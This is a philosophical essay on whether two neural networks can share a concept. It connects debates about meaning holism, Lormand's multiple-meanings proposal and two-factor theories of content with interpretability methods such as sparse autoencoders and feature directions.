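# Whether two neural networks can share a concept when the rest of their structure differs

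## What it would take for two systems to share a concept

Philosophers of language and mind have long asked what it takes for two people to mean the same thing by a word. The question now arises for artificial neural networks too, because researchers have begun to look inside them for patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and to label each pattern with an ordinary word. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a trained network turns an input into an output.

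Suppose an interpreter finds a pattern in language model A that becomes active on text about birds, and labels it "bird". She then finds a similar pattern in model B and gives it the same label. B is larger than A, splits text using a different vocabulary, and has patterns for penguins and for the poultry trade that A lacks. The shared label is not evidence that the models share a concept, because the interpreter supplied it both times. Whether they do depends on where such a pattern gets its meaning, and in particular on whether the meaning comes partly from the other patterns around it.

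### Holism, molecularism and atomism

Atomism is the view that each expression has its meaning independently of every other. Molecularism is the view that an expression's meaning depends on a small set of other expressions, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the expressions in a system depend on one another. According to Henry Jackman's *Meaning Holism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014, revised October 2026), holists claim that changing the meaning of any one term changes the meaning of every other term.

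His example shows how the dependence spreads. If the inferences people draw with a word fix its meaning, then "squirrel" depends on "animal", which is connected to "koala", which is connected to "Australia". Three steps therefore link "squirrel" to "Australia", though nobody would say you must know about Australia to understand "squirrel". Denials link words even more directly, since anyone who believes that squirrels are not buildings has already linked "squirrel" to "building". By the same reasoning, B's "penguin" and "poultry", both of which A lacks, affect what B's "bird" pattern means.

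Holists have several arguments for their view. W. V. Quine argued that an experiment tests a statement only together with background assumptions, any of which one might give up instead. If, as the positivists held, a statement's meaning is its method of verification, then the statement has no meaning apart from the theory around it. Block (1998) adds in *Holism* that students of Newtonian physics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together while solving problems, rather than defining each from words they already have. He also shows how functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, can lead to holism. Pain might lead one person to mutter "darn" and another to mutter "damn". If a theory of the whole mind defines pain, and that theory includes every difference that can matter, then these two people do not share pain, the desire to avoid it, or any belief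 that interacts with that desire. The same argument applies to two networks that differ in how readily they produce a single word.

Many arguments for holism rest on a short piece of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in roughly this form:

1. Some of the inferences that an expression enters into are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are part of its meaning, all of them are.
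3. So all of them are part of its meaning.

Atomists deny step 1 and molecularists deny step 2. Wright (2002), in *Fodor's Epistemic Intuitions of Analyticity*, traces the two steps to different origins. Step 1 follows from any theory that equates meaning with conceptual role or with verification. Step 2 is supposed to follow from the failure of the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is ("bachelors dislike commitment"). The reasoning is that without this distinction, nobody has a principled way to tell which inferences make up the meaning of "bachelor" and which merely use it.

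Block, a defender of holism, calls this support for step 2 fallacious. No principled number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bald. His objection seems logically right, but molecularists still need a way to pick the inferences that count. Pacherie argues in *Holophobia* (1994) that a weaker distinction is enough, based on what a cognitive system treats as if it were analytic. For a network, this would presumably mean that some connections of "bird" stay stable while others change, which one could at least look for.

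Atomists have a different problem, which is how to account for error. They usually tie the meaning of "cat" to a causal relation between cats and the word, with no other word involved, and Jerry Fodor even allowed for minds with exactly one belief. But if small dogs at dusk also prompt people to say "cat", the word is causally related to those dogs as well as to cats. The atomist then has to explain why it does not mean "cat or small dog at dusk" without appealing to anything else the speaker believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the proponents of such theories have not agreed on how to do this, and the theories are hard to apply to words like "of" and "unless". Someone interpreting a neural network meets the same problem whenever a "bird" pattern also responds to aeroplanes.

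Defeating both rivals would not establish holism. It would show only that the factors that fix the meanings of different terms depend on one another. As Jackman points out, the holist must also assume that every change in what fixes a meaning changes that meaning. Such an assumption can fail, as it does in an election, where the result depends on all the votes but most single votes could have gone the other way without changing it. Likewise, training makes the parts of a network depend on one another, but it does not follow that every difference among the parts makes a difference in meaning.

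### The instability objection

If every belief contributes to every meaning, then any difference in belief changes every meaning, and no two systems mean the same thing by anything. This is the instability objection. For example, someone who learns that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants would then mean something new by "elephant", and also by unrelated words such as "Tuesday".

Holism causes the most serious problems where people need a common subject matter. Two people disagree when one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. But if one accepts "dogs are good pets" and the other rejects it, the holist must hold that they mean different things by "dog" and "pet", so they have no common proposition to disagree about. For the same reason, a person who changes her mind does not disagree with her former self. Holism also implies that two people could agree on a proposition only if they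 already shared all their beliefs, in which case neither could tell the other anything new.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of holism, apply the objection to psychology. They argue that a law such as "the belief that one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenaline" requires many people to share that belief, and under holism hardly any two people do. Block replies that laws need not mention particular contents. "Anyone who wants a goal, and believes an action necessary for it, will try to perform the action" generalises over goals and actions, so it can be true of people who never have the same goal. He concedes that any given holistic state will occur rarely and briefly, like the complete contents of a computer's memory and disk at one instant.

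Interpretability researchers have reason to want laws of the kind that Block gives up. A claim such as "suppressing the deception feature makes models more honest" is about a specific content and presupposes that many models have it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that if models converge in their algorithms but not in their internal representations, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

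The objection applies quite directly to language models. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that these models rest on a holistic picture of word meaning, on which a word's meaning depends on the words that occur around it. They illustrate this with a toy table of counts. "Dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The same counts are 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". Each row of counts is a vector, a list of numbers that one can also read as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", and about 0.06 for "bird" and "cat". Adding "feather" to the words counted gives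 every row a fourth entry. Every word then has a different vector, because a list of four numbers is never identical to a list of three.

Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, grants that holism has such problems in principle but maintains that it avoids them in practice. Eric Lormand (1996) replies that one symbol carries several separable meanings, so two systems can share some of them and differ in others. Such replies can be applied to a neural network only if something in the network serves as the symbol.

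### What an interpreter finds inside a network

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each number is the activation of one neuron. The layer's activation space is the set of all possible activation vectors, and it has d dimensions if each vector has d entries. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a vector called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and each component reads from it and adds its output to it.

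It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Often it does not: many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have no apparent connection. Interpreters therefore look for directions in activation space instead. Write φ for a direction and h(x) for the activation vector on input x. The projection φᵀh(x) then measures how far the vector points in that direction. According to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, the whole vector is approximately a weighted sum of meaningful directions,

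h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ,

with weights α that vary from input to input. A feature is an interpretable pattern of activation, and researchers usually treat it as one of these directions. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition: a feature's activity must predict the presence of the concept and must also make a difference to what the model does with it.

A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks encode far more than d features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, since many features must then share each neuron. It remains a hypothesis, and Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

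Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool for finding the directions. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. Its encoder turns each vector h into a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active, and its decoder D rebuilds h from those few. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large body of text. The left-hand term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the right-hand term penalises the total activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z has its own direction in the decoder, and the directions together form a dictionary. A person or an automated pipeline then reads the passages on which an entry is most active and names it. A label such as "bird" usually comes about in this way.

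The dictionary depends on the tool as well as on the model. A larger SAE may split one feature into several, so that "bank" becomes "investment bank" and "river bank". Barez and colleagues report that SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half their features. An interpreter may therefore fail to find the same "bird" feature twice in model A, even before comparing it with model B. Many in the field take such results as a sign that they have not yet found the true dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a single true dictionary exists, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

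### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two incompatible ways. Olah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on circuits, wrote of features connected by weights, which places features inside the network. Elhage and colleagues in 2022 wrote of neurons that fire in the presence of a feature such as the colour red, which places features in the input image. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects such passages and sorts them using the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosophy of cognitive science. The vehicle is the physical or numerical item that represents something, such as a neuron's activation or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as redness or birds. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Researchers also use "feature" for different kinds of vehicle.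 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Williams and colleagues say that a vehicle might get its content from its relations to inputs, to outputs, to training examples, or to other vehicles. The last option brings holism into the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops a functionalist account, on which a vehicle has its content because of its causal role. In the paper's example, a pair of internal variables represents sameness of facial expression, provided that the variables on either side of the pair already have contents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a problem that any such account must solve. A state that is causally or statistically related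 to birds will be similarly related to feathers, to nests and to the word "bird", and a theory of content has to explain why the state represents one of these and not the others.

These disputes are hard to avoid by comparing vehicles directly, because the axes of two networks have no given correspondence. If we multiply everything that a network's components write into its residual stream by a rotation matrix R, and replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WR⁻¹, the two changes cancel, because WR⁻¹(Rh) = Wh for any activation vector h. Leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the coordinates of its activation vectors have changed. Barez and colleagues say such a space has no privileged basis, because no operation singles out its axes.

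Rotating the neuron activations inside a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately, would change the result because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually. The order of the neurons is still arbitrary, since renumbering them and moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them leaves the output unchanged. Neuron 117 in model A therefore does not necessarily correspond to neuron 117 in model B. If B has more neurons than A, the two sets cannot be matched one to one.

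Having the same vehicle is therefore not necessary for having the same content, unless one is willing to say that a rotated copy of a network has lost all the original's concepts. It is not sufficient either, because a direction with the same coordinates in A and B may respond to birds in one and to tax law in the other, just as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. A comparison has to consider what activates the vehicles, what effects they have, and how they relate to their neighbours.

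### Identity, similarity and translation

Asking whether A and B share the concept of a bird can mean asking whether the two contents are identical, whether they are similar, or whether one can be translated into the other. These questions can have different answers. Identity is all or nothing and transitive, so if A's "bird" has the same content as B's, and B's the same as C's, then A's has the same content as C's. The instability objection concerns identity, and a strict holist has to say that the contents are not identical whenever the two systems differ at all.

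Similarity comes in degrees and is not transitive, since a long series of small differences can connect two contents that have little in common. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block proposed replacing the choice between same and different with degrees of similarity, though Block conceded in 1998 that nobody had specific suggestions about the dimensions along which meanings are similar. Anyone who claims that two meanings are similar must also specify in what respect. Otherwise, as Grindrod and colleagues note, every meaning would count as similar to every other, because any two things are alike in some way.

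Translation carries something from one system to another while preserving what matters for some purpose. Ferdinand de Saussure observed that English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, where French has only "mouton". Because "sheep" contrasts with "mutton" and "mouton" has no such contrast, "sheep" and "mouton" differ in value on Saussure's holistic view. A translator can still render "mouton" as "sheep" when it means the animal and "mutton" when it means the meat. Translation between sets of word vectors can be done with a geometric mapping. Hamilton and colleagues (2016), whose work Grindrod and colleagues describe, built separate word spaces from texts of different historical periods and then mapped them onto one another as closely as they could. The fit did not imply that each word had kept its meaning. They tested the mapping by checking whether it revealed changes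 that scholars already knew of, such as the drift of "awful" from awe-inspiring to bad.

Hilary Putnam and Stephen Stich doubted that translation is objective. As Block reports their view, a translator has to decide how much weight to give similarity of reference and how much to give similarity of role, and that decision reflects the translator's values. Anyone who reports that two models share a feature has made this kind of decision, at least in choosing what to measure.

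## The proposal that one symbol has many meanings

A holist can keep a strict notion of identity and still let two different systems share something if a symbol's meaning has parts. In *How to be a meaning holist*, Lormand (1996) grants that holism's main difficulty is its threat to stability, by which he means shared meaning between representations in two systems. He aims to show that holism, "even at its most extreme", can accommodate this stability and even increase it. He also argues against the alternatives to holism, at least for mental representations.

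Holists usually treat instability as a drawback and try to limit it, but Lormand makes the bolder claim that his proposal increases stability, and he counts this in holism's favour. Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, reconstruct his argument in detail and then reject it. If he were right, they say, much work in the philosophy of mind and language would rest on a mistake, because it treats instability as the main reason to reject holism.

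### From links to units

Margolis and Laurence frame their discussion in terms of an internal system of representation, where thoughts have simpler parts much as sentences have words. They call these parts concepts and write them in square brackets, so [bird] is the concept of a bird and [some birds fly] is a thought containing it. This notation can mislead because it gives two people's symbols the same name when the question is whether those symbols have the same meaning. Margolis and Laurence therefore suggest that the names should pick out symbols by something other than meaning. The brackets then name vehicles rather than contents, as an interpreter's label "bird" does when she first attaches it to a direction in model A.

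For the sake of exposition, Lormand adopts the strong holism that the instability objection attacks. He acknowledges that on this view a person could not complete even a simple deduction without equivocating. Suppose she believes that all birds have wings, learns that Tweetie is a bird, and concludes that Tweetie has wings. Accepting the new premise gives her a new belief about birds, which changes what [bird] means, so the two premises no longer concern the same thing.

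Lormand's way out, as Margolis and Laurence report it, starts from all the causal and inferential links that a concept might enter into. For [bird] these would include links from the sight of feathers, from the sound of the word, and to the expectation that the thing will fly off. He then divides the links into classes, which may overlap, and calls each class a unit. To a first approximation, a unit is "a separable rough test for the acceptable use of that representation". Lormand's examples for [bird] are:

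- [feathered flying animal]
- [thing called "a bird" by mommy]
- [thing that is similar enough to B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ], where the Bs are particular things that the thinker has taken to be birds.

Each unit counts as one of the symbol's meanings, and the symbol's total meaning is the collection of its units. Two symbols have the same total meaning when they have all the same units, and they share meaning when they have at least one unit in common. A change of belief may alter only one of a symbol's units. Lormand can therefore accept that every change of belief changes the total meaning of every concept, while holding that each concept need not lose more than one of its meanings.

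Lormand's proposal differs from ordinary ambiguity because all the units of [bird] belong to a single use of the symbol at once, whereas a speaker normally uses "bank" with only one of its two meanings. It also differs from molecularism because Lormand does not have to pick out a few privileged inferences that make up the meaning of [bird]. He is even willing to count very weak tests, such as being smaller than the Milky Way, which almost everything on Earth would pass. He expects a complete list of the tests for a typical concept to involve virtually all of the thinker's other concepts, so the symbol as a whole depends on those concepts as much as holists say it does.

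The proposal also differs from Harman and Block's suggestion to replace sameness with degrees of similarity. A unit is either common to two symbols or not, and anyone who claims that the symbols share meaning can name the unit they share. Sharing some meaning is still not transitive. If U(s) = {1, 2}, U(t) = {2, 3} and U(v) = {3, 4}, then s shares a meaning with t, and t shares one with v, but s and v share none.

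### Larry, Moe and Tweetie

Lormand illustrates the idea with two brothers, Larry and Moe. Larry's [bird] has all three of the units listed above. Moe, who is perhaps blind, associates [bird] with what mommy calls "a bird", but not with feathered flying animals or with similarity to B₁, …, Bₙ. The brothers therefore share one of these three units.

Lormand treats a belief about birds as a bundle of more specific beliefs, one for each unit. When each brother says that Tweetie is a bird, the bundles compare as follows.

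| Unit | In Larry's [bird]? | In Moe's [bird]? | Result when both say "Tweetie is a bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [feathered flying animal] | Yes | No | Only Larry thereby believes that Tweetie is a feathered flying animal |
| [thing called "a bird" by mommy] | Yes | Yes | Both believe that mommy calls Tweetie "a bird" |
| [thing that is similar enough to B₁, …, Bₙ] | Yes | No | Only Larry thereby believes that Tweetie is similar enough to those things |

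Their agreement is the specific belief they share in the middle row. An ordinary holist has no such row because he gives each symbol a single meaning.

Margolis and Laurence add, on Lormand's behalf, that the brothers disagree about whether Tweetie is a feathered flying animal. The table does not establish this, because Moe does not use that test for [bird] and may have no opinion about whether Tweetie passes it. To disagree, he would have to believe, for instance, that Tweetie cannot fly. The unit they share gives a clearer case. Suppose Larry says that Tweetie is a bird and Moe denies it, because he has heard mommy call Tweetie "a bat". Larry then accepts, and Moe rejects, the proposition that mommy calls Tweetie "a bird". If the unit really is the same for both, they disagree about a common proposition, contrary to the instability objection.

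Larry and Moe are brothers, so the test [thing called "a bird" by mommy] refers them both to the same woman. Two children from different families might each apply this test but consult different women. Whether the unit is common to both children thus depends on what [mommy] means for each of them, and [mommy] is another concept in the network.

### Adding reference to the list

Lormand then compares his view with purely referential theories, on which the meaning of [bird] is just what it refers to, namely birds. These theories are attractive because reference seems to stay the same through most changes of belief. For example, a child who learns that some birds cannot fly still refers to the same animals.

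On Lormand's theory, a symbol already has many meanings, so a holist can add its referent to the list. The list then includes every meaning that the referential theory recognises, so two symbols that share a meaning on the referential theory also share it on Lormand's. His theory is therefore at least as stable as the referential theory, if one measures stability by the number of shared meanings.

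Lormand's units are meant to supply meaning beyond reference. Psychologists need this because two representations of the same thing can have different effects on thought and action. Someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* may not recognize the name "Samuel Clemens", although both names refer to the same man. A purely referential theory gives the two names the same meaning, so it can't capture this difference. Lormand's units distinguish the names, and two people who have a unit in common share a meaning as well as a referent. He therefore claims that holism provides more stability than its rival.

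Whether adding units makes meaning more stable depends on how stability is measured. A longer list of meanings can increase the number that two people share and never reduces it, but it makes their lists less likely to match throughout. Lormand's account of agreement needs only the first, weaker kind of stability, but Margolis and Laurence are right that he has at best secured stability in some of a concept's meanings, not in its meaning. Two-factor theories already combine the referent with a symbol's role inside the system, so anything new in the proposal has to come from the units.

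### When a bird has more in common with a frog

Margolis and Laurence use another story about the brothers to argue that sharing units is also a poor guide to having the same concept. Larry believes, wrongly, that birds sometimes croak, and he also believes that Susie is afraid of birds. Moe believes, correctly, that frogs sometimes croak and that Susie is afraid of frogs. If these beliefs supply tests, Larry's [bird] and Moe's [frog] share two units, one about croaking and one about Susie. Larry's [bird] and Moe's [bird] still share only the unit about what mommy says. Larry's [bird] is therefore closer to Moe's [frog] than to Moe's [bird] when measured by the number of shared units.

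The result also applies to what the brothers tell each other. If both say that Tweetie is a bird, they share one specific belief. If Larry says "Tweetie is a bird" and Moe says "Tweetie is a frog", they share two, since both think that Tweetie is one of the things that croak and one of the things that frighten Susie. By Lormand's method, then, the brothers agree more in the second conversation than in the first, even though the second sounds like a disagreement.

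Allowing weak tests makes the problem worse. If the test "is smaller than the Milky Way" counts as a meaning of [bird], it presumably also counts as a meaning of [frog], [teaspoon] and [cathedral]. Then almost any two concepts of ordinary objects share at least one meaning, and we learn almost nothing from being told only that two symbols share meaning.

The obvious remedy is to give some units more weight than others, so that croaking counts for less in [bird] than having feathers does. But the holist would then need a principle for assigning the weights, much as the molecularist needs one for picking the inferences that count, though a scale of weights may be easier to defend than a sharp boundary.

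Margolis and Laurence allow that Lormand might do without a richer notion of sameness. He could compare Larry's [bird] and Moe's [bird] test by test without asking whether they are the same concept. The brothers agree about mommy's word for Tweetie and may disagree about its feathers, and nothing further would need to be settled. Lormand would give up a notion that most people take for granted, but he would still have a usable account of agreement and disagreement, as long as each unit is the same for both brothers.

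### How a belief about feathers reaches mommy

That condition is the target of their second objection. A unit such as [feathered flying animal] consists of other concepts, and under strong holism the meanings of those concepts depend on the rest of the network. Suppose Larry learns something new about feathers. Margolis and Laurence trace the effect through his other concepts:

[feather] → [bird] → [animal] → [human] → [mommy]

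The new belief changes the meaning of [feather], and so of the unit [feathered flying animal], which is one of the meanings of [bird]. Larry believes that birds are animals, so [animal] changes with [bird]. His beliefs also connect animals with humans and humans with his mother, so [human] and [mommy] change too. The change in [mommy] changes the unit [thing called "a bird" by mommy]. The remaining unit is the test of being similar enough to B₁, …, Bₙ. If Larry also believes that mommy's hair is similar to his own, the change in [mommy] changes [similar], and so changes this unit.

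All three units have changed, though Larry learned something only about feathers. If Moe has not learned the same thing, the brothers no longer share the one unit they had in common, and they no longer agree about Tweetie. On the standard form of holism, one new belief changes the single meaning of every concept. Margolis and Laurence conclude that Lormand's version is no improvement, because one new belief then changes all of the many meanings of every concept.

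Any other beliefs that connected the concepts would work as well as the ones in this chain. The same conclusion follows more quickly from Lormand's own statement that a complete list of tests for a typical concept would involve virtually every other concept. If that is true, the concept [feather] already figures in tests for most of Larry's concepts, and a change in its meaning reaches their units almost at once.

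One step in this argument is open to question. Margolis and Laurence treat the change in [mommy] as enough to change every unit in which [mommy] occurs, but on Lormand's view only one of its meanings need change. Lormand might answer that the unit [thing called "a bird" by mommy] also has several meanings, because its parts do, and that most of these are unaffected. But it is hard to say what "unaffected" means here. The other meanings of [mommy] are units containing further concepts, perhaps [woman] and [home], and the belief about feathers has changed at least one meaning of each of those. Lormand would have to find surviving meanings of [woman] and [home], and then of the concepts in their units, to claim that a meaning of [mommy] survives. This search either returns to concepts already examined or ends at something whose sameness does not depend on the network. So the objection seems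 to apply to this answer too, unless the network contains some fixed points.

### Atomic units

Lormand makes roughly this proposal in a footnote that Margolis and Laurence quote, suggesting that a fairly small set of semantically atomic representations may be enough to specify the meanings of all the others. An atomic representation has a primitive meaning, which does not depend on its links to other representations, and may also have non-primitive meanings. A unit made up entirely of atomic representations would then have a meaning independent of the rest of the system.

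Suppose that [red], [round] and [sweet] are atomic in this sense. One of Larry's tests for [apple] might be [red, round and sweet], and another might be [thing mommy puts in my lunch box]. A new belief about feathers could change the second test through [mommy], but not the first. If Moe's [red], [round] and [sweet] have the same primitive meanings, the brothers can share the first test whatever else they believe.

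Margolis and Laurence reply that Lormand has abandoned his original project. He promised stability for the most extreme holism, but his theory has two components, one of which is not holistic. They add that the non-holistic component alone provides the stability, because the only stable units are those that contain no concept whose meaning depends on the network. The referents he adds to the list likewise bring stability only to the extent that something other than the network fixes them.

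Whether this abandons holism depends on whether holism is a claim about symbols or about each of their meanings. In his abstract, Lormand describes holism as roughly the view that each representation depends semantically on every other. An atomic representation can fit that description because some of its meanings depend on the network, even though its primitive meaning does not. Lormand could therefore be a holist about symbols but not about all their meanings. Margolis and Laurence take holism to cover the meanings themselves, and on that reading the footnote is a retreat from holism. Their point about the source of the stability holds on either reading.

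They may, however, underestimate how much a small fixed base of atomic concepts could provide. Twenty such concepts form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, any of which might serve as a test for something. Two people with the same atomic concepts could then share many fine-grained meanings beyond reference, which would support part of Lormand's comparison with purely referential theories. But he would also face the atomist's difficulty in explaining error.

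### Replies that do without shared units

Kelly Becker continued the exchange in the *Journal of Philosophy* at the end of 1998 with a short paper, "On the Perfectly General Nature of Instability in Meaning Holism". Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, cites it with Lormand's paper and the reply by Margolis and Laurence as a debate in which all sides assume that holism leads to instability.

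Becker's dissertation, *Meaning Holism: An Articulation and Defense* (1999), argues for holism from Quine's rejection of the analytic/synthetic distinction and accepts the resulting instability of meaning. On this view, people do not share the meanings of their expressions, but Becker argues that they still communicate. This denies an assumption that Grindrod and colleagues call plausible, that communication succeeds only if speaker and hearer identify the same meaning. Becker also models the inferential relations among sentences with conditional subjective probabilities, which measure how confident a person would be in one sentence given another. On such a model, even two people who accept exactly the same sentences could presumably mean different things by them, because these probabilities could differ. This kind of defence does not need Lormand's units, since it does not require any meaning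 to be shared.

Jackman argues that a meaning can depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does, just as an election result need not change with a single vote. The rest of the debate assumes the opposite. Only what he calls radical holism, in which every change of belief changes meaning, makes meanings unstable. In moderate holism, many different sets of beliefs can yield the same meaning.

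He borrows N. L. Wilson's Principle of Charity to show that a moderate holism is possible. On this principle, a speaker's words refer to whatever would make the greatest number of her beliefs true, with deeply held beliefs given more weight. Someone who regularly calls salamanders "lizards" does not mean "lizard or salamander" by the word, because that reading would falsify his more central beliefs that all lizards are reptiles and that he means by "lizard" what zoologists mean. This account is holistic because all of a speaker's beliefs help to fix what each word refers to, but few changes of belief will change a word's reference. For example, a person who comes to believe that elephants are afraid of mice still means elephants by "elephant".

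This would stop the chain of changes at the first step. Larry's new belief about feathers adds one more to the beliefs that determine what [feather] refers to, and the things that best fit his beliefs are presumably still feathers. If the meaning of [feather] has not changed, there is no change to pass on to [bird] or [mommy]. The reply works whether or not symbols have multiple meanings.

It does not solve the problem for Lormand's units, however. A unit is a class of links inside the thinker, meant to capture psychological differences that reference misses. Jackman observes that meaning tends to be unstable when philosophers identify it with something internal like this, because the internal facts change whenever beliefs do. His stable meanings are referents, and he allows that we may also need finer-grained "conceptions", though he would treat both as holistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia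 of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* identify a related problem. The usual arguments for holism assume a close connection between meaning and use, so a holist who loosens that connection to gain stability may lose the reasons for being a holist.

A moderate holist would need a rule for neural networks that states which differences in the connections around a feature leave its meaning unchanged. The Principle of Charity offers no ready-made rule, because it starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and a direction in activation space is not a sentence. Lormand's proposal has also not become the standard answer to instability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses six ways of coping with instability, none of which gives a symbol multiple meanings. Grindrod and colleagues cite Lormand for the importance of the problem, but answer it for language models by appealing to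 similarity.

### What the proposal still needs

These objections do not refute the definition of partial sharing. If two systems have some units in common, one can list the units of a symbol in each system and state which are shared. This list is more informative than a verdict of "same" or "different", and the systems do not have to match anywhere else. The frog is still a difficulty, because the list does not show how many shared units, or which ones, are enough for a shared concept.

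But the definition cannot establish the initial set of shared units. Something independent of the two networks has to determine that at least some of their units are the same. In the story of Larry and Moe, their mother plausibly does this, because she is the same woman for both brothers and either calls Tweetie "a bird" or does not, whatever they believe about feathers or hair. For two language models, researchers can give both the same passages of text, and which passages these are does not depend on either model's internal connections.

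## Dividing meaning into reference and role, or total and local content

Two-factor theorists also look outside the thinker for something two systems can share. They divide an expression's meaning into wide content, which is what the expression refers to or what would make it true, and narrow content, which is its role inside the thinker. Unlike Lormand, who gives a symbol many units of the same kind, they give it two different kinds of meaning.

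### Reference for agreement, role for psychology

The role of an expression covers what leads a thinker to use it and what she then infers or does, including what she would have done in other circumstances. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), Block traces the contemporary interest in such roles to Gilbert Harman's papers and a 1977 paper by Hartry Field. Block had recommended an approach to meaning that would serve the foundations of psychology in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986).

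In *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, Block (1993) later used the two factors to answer the instability objection. He considers someone who asserts "Toads cause warts" and then changes her mind. If holism is true of narrow content, the change alters the role of every word she has. But "toad" still refers to toads, so what she now denies has the same truth conditions as what she once asserted. Two people can disagree about toads for the same reason. Block compares this to sorting bathtubs. An architect may correctly count two tubs as the same because they match in size and shape, and an economist may correctly do so because they match in price and working life.

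Wide content suits communication, where people mostly want information. If a radio announcer reports that Bigbucks won the Kentucky Derby, listeners can use the news without knowing how the announcer thinks of horses or races. Narrow content is suited to explaining behaviour. It can account for why Oedipus accepts "I am married to Jocasta" but rejects "I am married to Mom", although the two sentences have the same truth conditions.

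Roles can also match when truth conditions differ. Block imagines a duplicate of himself on a duplicate planet, where the man called Feynman is a front for a shy genius who feeds him his lines. Block and his duplicate both say "Feynman was a genius". Their internal states match, but only Block's statement is true. He concludes that narrow contents have no truth values of their own.

The drawback is that ordinary people share only one of the two factors. Block accepts that his narrow content for "Hesperus" differs from that of everyone except an exact duplicate. Field defined sameness of role by conditional subjective probabilities, like those in Becker's model, but Block notes that this criterion applies only within a single person, so it provides no comparison between people.

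The theory also works only if reference stays outside the holism. Harman preferred a single factor, a "long-arm" role that extends from the thinker into the world. According to Block, treating that whole role holistically brings back the instability objection, because no separate and stable factor remains.

### Comparing roles by what they refer to

Once two people share reference, one can use it to compare their roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method, which is to classify each inference by the wide content of its parts. Suppose Ann and Ben both infer from "cat" to "mammal", "pet" and "purrs". Ann also infers "hates water", and Ben infers "hunts at night". A strict holist cannot say that they share even the inference to "mammal", since that word too has a different role for each of them. But if we replace every word with what it refers to, their inferences become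 pairs:

- Ann: (cats, mammals), (cats, pets), (cats, things that purr), (cats, things that hate water)
- Ben: (cats, mammals), (cats, pets), (cats, things that purr), (cats, things that hunt at night)

They have three of the five pairs in common. Counting them doesn't require assuming that Ann and Ben have the same narrow content for any word, so it avoids the circular requirement to match all the other roles before comparing any two.

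The method gives an odd result for duplicates. On Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary copy of our planet, a different liquid fills the lakes and people call it "water". Our inferences about water concern H₂O and theirs concern the other liquid, so the two lists have no "water" pairs in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its notes that the narrow contents of "water" are then not similar at all, though narrow content was meant to capture what such duplicates share. The method also hides some differences in thought. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, so the method treats an inference from one name to the other as a step from Venus to Venus. That step looks trivial, even though astronomers had to discover that the two names refer to the same planet.

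### What joins a role to a referent

Fodor and Lepore object that nothing in a two-factor theory ties a word's role to its reference. They ask why a sentence could not have the role of "Water is wet" but be true if and only if four is a prime number. A person with such a sentence would drink water, wash in it and expect it to fall from clouds, while her word "water" referred to a number. This seems absurd, and a two-factor theorist should explain what rules it out.

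Block replies that everyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the problem, including Fodor and Lepore. He does not know whether such a thinker is possible, but he suspects that one could argue for the possibility from the way speakers defer to their language community. He also holds that narrow content determines truth conditions relative to a context, which connects the two factors to some extent. His reply is fair but incomplete. He has more need than his critics to explain why role and reference belong together, because he claims that they are two factors of one meaning and his critics do not.

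*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* defends a looser tie between a concept's referential content, the category it represents, and its cognitive content, the set of properties under which it represents that category. People can make mistakes with each separately. Someone who takes a ferret for a cat has misapplied the referential content. Someone who correctly identifies a tailless cat may still represent it as having a tail. In an extreme case, a trusted friend tells you that rhinoceroses are purple, fuzzy and round and grow on trees. You might then have a concept that refers to rhinoceroses, because you defer to your friend, but describes something more like a fruit.

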